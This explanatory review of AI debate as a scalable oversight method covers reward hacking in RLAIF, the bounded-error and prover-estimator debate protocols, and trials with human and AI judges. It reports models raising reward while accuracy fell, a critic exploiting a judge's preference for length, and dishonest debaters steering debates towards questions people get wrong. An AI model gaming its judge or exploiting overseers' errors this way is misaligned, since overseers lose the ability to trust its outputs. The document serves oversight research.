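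There is good evidence that a system can learn to exploit a fixed way of combining votes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. As training continued, the reward rose while accuracy fell. Averaging the eight verdicts did not prevent this, because they shared the judge's systematic errors.

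The researchers then added a critic, the same model instructed to argue against the solution. The judge read the solution and the critique before giving its verdicts. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on, which matters more than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

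The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real flaw.

### Debate and the questions people answer

A solution followed by a critique is a short form of debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to judge work that people cannot check in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a longer debate could work. One AI system, the proposer, makes a large change to a program. Another, the challenger, claims that one function now returns the wrong value for a particular input. The proposer traces the function step by step. The challenger disputes a step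 that calls a library, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The challenger replies that the company's servers run a different version from the one documented. A person can then settle the debate by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

The result then depends entirely on that person's answer. Suppose the full argument for a correct change consists of 1,000 such questions, and people get ten of them wrong. If a debate ended on a question chosen at random, people would give the wrong answer 1% of the time. But a dishonest challenger that knows which questions people get wrong can lead every debate to one of them and win.

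### Letting the challenger overwrite some answers

In 2025 Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, both then at AISI, proposed a way to make debate safe even if people make systematic errors, provided that they don't make too many. It works as follows:

1. The developer assumes that people answer at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions wrongly. Nobody needs to know which ones.
2. The proposer defends a statement, and the challenger tries to refute it.
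3. The challenger chooses a rule $R$ that marks some questions. Whenever the debate asks people a marked question, the challenger can replace their answer.
4. The developer checks that $R$ marks at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions.
5. The developer accepts the statement only if the proposer still wins.

If $\mu$ is the distribution from which the questions come, the limit on the challenger is

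$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[R(x) = 1] \le \epsilon$$

The challenger can defeat a false statement by marking exactly the questions that people get wrong and supplying the right answers, so the statement cannot win because of people's mistakes. But the challenger can also overwrite correct answers to defeat a true statement. If both AI systems have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win if and only if some argument for the statement would survive any set of errors up to the limit.

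Suppose a statement depends on whether most of 100 tests came out well, and the tests are among 1,000 equally likely questions. With $\epsilon = 1\%$, the challenger can overwrite ten answers. If 70 tests came out well, the statement survives, because the challenger would have to change 20 answers to remove the majority. If only 55 came out well, five changes are enough and the statement fails, even if it is true.

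The rule $R$ has to cover every question that could come up, so it is far too large to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of the challenger at the start and asking the copy whether it would mark a given question. The developer resets the copy after each question so that its answers cannot depend on what it has already seen. The developer then estimates how often the copy marks questions by trying it on a sample from $\mu$. However, the saved copy must have worked out its whole strategy in advance. Hilton and Irving consider building the strategy up gradually during the debate, but do not know how to do so when questions in different parts of the debate overlap.

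### Which questions, and how many errors?

Hilton and Irving raise the first difficulty themselves. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may ask very strange questions, most of which fall into the remaining 1%. If the developer measures the challenger's limit over normal questions, the challenger can overwrite nearly every answer in the debate, so hardly any statement survives. Measuring it over the debate's own questions lets the challenger correct only 1% of the answers, although people may be wrong about most of them. The developer can at least observe which questions trained debaters ask, but must still assume that people rarely err on them.

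A reader of the proposal asked how anyone could measure $\epsilon$ when many of the questions have no known answer. One option given in the reply is to compare ordinary answers with more accurate ones, which the developer can sometimes get by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time. If such a team agreed with all of 300 randomly chosen answers, the developer could be 95% confident that the team would disagree with fewer than 1% of the rest. This comparison would miss any mistake that the team also makes.

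The other option is to raise $\epsilon$ until the protocol starts to obstruct useful work, and then lower it slightly. Hilton and Irving admit that this is not ideal. The resulting value reflects how many errors the protocol can allow for without obstructing useful work, which may be fewer than people make.

The same reader also offered an analogy with the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. No general method can solve it. In the analogy, a hypothetical judge can nevertheless answer every such question, and the debate is about one particular program. The programs that could help settle the question are a tiny fraction of all programs, so the challenger can mark all of them without exceeding the limit. The proposer can then win only by proving the answer without the judge's help.

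The objection assumes that the challenger knows the topic before choosing what to mark. This is true in the protocol, because the developer saves the copy after the debate's opening question. The objection suggests that the protocol might reject almost everything, though it would still be safe, because the challenger's extra power can only cause more statements to fail. Lowering $\epsilon$ to make the protocol useful would not help, because the developer would have to make it so small that it no longer covered people's real mistakes. A natural response is to count errors only among the questions that bear on the argument, and later protocols do something similar.

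### Arguments that withstand some errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* deals with a different weakness of debate. A challenger may know that an argument contains a flaw but be unable to find it. Suppose the proposer claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. The proposer divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both systems can quickly establish that the number is not prime, but finding a factor could take them longer than they have, so the challenger can't tell which range to dispute.

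In prover-estimator debate, the challenger gives each sub-claim a probability instead of choosing one to dispute. The proposer must pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If the challenger gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor, a proposer who doesn't know where the factor is can gain very little. The debate continues on the sub-claim the proposer picks, and a human judges only the last round.

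A challenger could defeat true claims this way as well, by giving low probabilities to many of their sub-claims. The proposer therefore needs a stable argument. An argument has stability $\rho$ if changing each sub-claim's answer with probability at most $\epsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. When 66 of 99 published studies support a drug, 17 of them must be wrong to overturn the majority, and $\rho$ is about 4. When 50 of 99 support it, one error is enough, and $\rho$ is 50. True claims with only unstable arguments lose, but an honest challenger can still defeat false claims on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the definition of stability in July 2026 to correct an error in their main theorem.

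Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, reach a stronger guarantee with simpler rules. The challenger either shows that the proposer's argument is too sensitive, which ends the debate, or picks a sub-claim at random, weighting some more heavily where necessary. If the proposer claims that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when fewer than half do, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a random pick finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. The guarantee holds for every question, not only on average.

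With $d$ levels of sub-claims, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. For $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of exposing the false claim. Checking the entire argument would require asking people roughly 970,000 questions ($99^3$). Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking questions.

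Both sets of researchers treat the final human answer as correct by definition. If that answer can be wrong, stability gives some protection. Suppose each final answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $4^3 \times 0.1\%$, or 6.4%. But if everybody holds the same false belief about a question, the chance of a wrong answer to it is 100%, and the bound is useless. Whether the conclusion is still right then depends on how many questions the belief affects. The claim about 66 supporting studies is still accepted if people wrongly reject 16 of them, but not if they reject 17.

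In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. Their alternative uses a single system and a procedure, fixed by the developer, that turns human answers into a conclusion. The system claims to know what people would answer at each step and proves that the conclusion follows from those answers. The developer then checks a sample of the answers by asking people. This works if changing a small fraction of the answers would not change the conclusion.

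The same margin can allow for human mistakes. Suppose the conclusion tolerates 10% wrong answers and people err on 5% of the questions. To reach a false conclusion, the AI system must answer more than 10% of the questions wrongly, so it must disagree with people on more than 5%. Sixty random checks would reveal a disagreement about 95% of the time. Here $\epsilon$ refers to the questions in the procedure itself, so the halting analogy is weaker.

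Chen and colleagues suggest making a procedure more tolerant of human error by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. If the wording causes the error, rephrasing may help, as it did for the football fans who estimated a margin instead of picking a winner. Asking several people will not remove an error they share.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this method more efficient by returning the AI system to an earlier state between checks, much as Hilton and Irving reset the saved challenger. In the paper's test, the developer's side needed a median of about 76 answers to check calculations that used up to 67 million. A program that recognises handwritten digits supplied the answers, so the test measured efficiency but not how well the method works when humans make errors.

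### Debates with human judges

AISI lists a trial of prover-estimator debate with people and experiments on how small changes affect such protocols in practice as future work. Published trials with human judges have used simpler debates, and none of those discussed here let the challenger overwrite answers.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across five experiments, they asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft or nuclear fusion. About half began with a false general belief, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over three rounds, one for each statement.

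| What people saw or did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judgements | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate are statistically significant, but people in the debate group started well below those with a single adviser, so the two groups' final scores differ by less than the gains suggest. Group discussion after the debate did not improve scores further. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, since people who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time.

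The adviser in this experiment had to argue for the false statement half the time, which makes it a weak baseline for the reason given earlier about other debate studies. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no protocol that had beaten an adviser free to choose its own answer in a test with human judges and a modern frontier model, and this experiment does not provide one. The debaters had also not trained against these judges, so the results are weak evidence about systems that have learned where people make mistakes.

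Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, after instructing some to hold true beliefs and others false ones. In panels of seven copies of one model, 16.5% of judges in a correct minority gave up their answer during discussion, while 8.6% of judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. In panels of different models with different personas, 11.1% of judges in a correct minority gave up their answer and 27.8% of those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. This gives some support to the suggestion by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues that diverse juries could make it harder for a debater to exploit judges' errors.

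A judge must also make good use of the criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges programming and logic problems, each with a proposed answer. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had the critic's opinion to rely on. Further rounds after the first critique added almost nothing.

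### An informed minority or a limit on errors

The surprisingly popular rule can succeed even if the majority is wrong about every question, as long as some people know the right answer to each one and the group underestimates how many do. The bounded-error protocol allows for questions that nobody knows the answer to, but these must be rare, and the conclusion must not depend on too many of them.

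Suppose a debate can end on any of 100 equally likely questions. On 40 of them, most evaluators are wrong but 30% know the answer and realise that others don't. On another three, everyone is wrong. If the developer relies on majority votes, 43% of the answers will be wrong, and hardly any argument could tolerate that many errors. If the developer uses only the surprisingly popular rule, it can correct the 40 but not the three, and a dishonest debater will steer the debate towards those three. Using the rule and letting the challenger overwrite 3% of the answers would cover both kinds of error, provided that the argument can tolerate having those answers overwritten.

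This combination is untested, and it would be expensive because each final question would need a group of evaluators instead of one. The evaluators would also have to predict one another's answers to questions that AI systems had selected, and these questions may be unlike any they have seen before. Debaters trained against the combination would look for questions on which the rule fails. An error rate of 3% before training could be much higher afterwards, so the developer would have to measure it again on the questions that the trained debaters reach.
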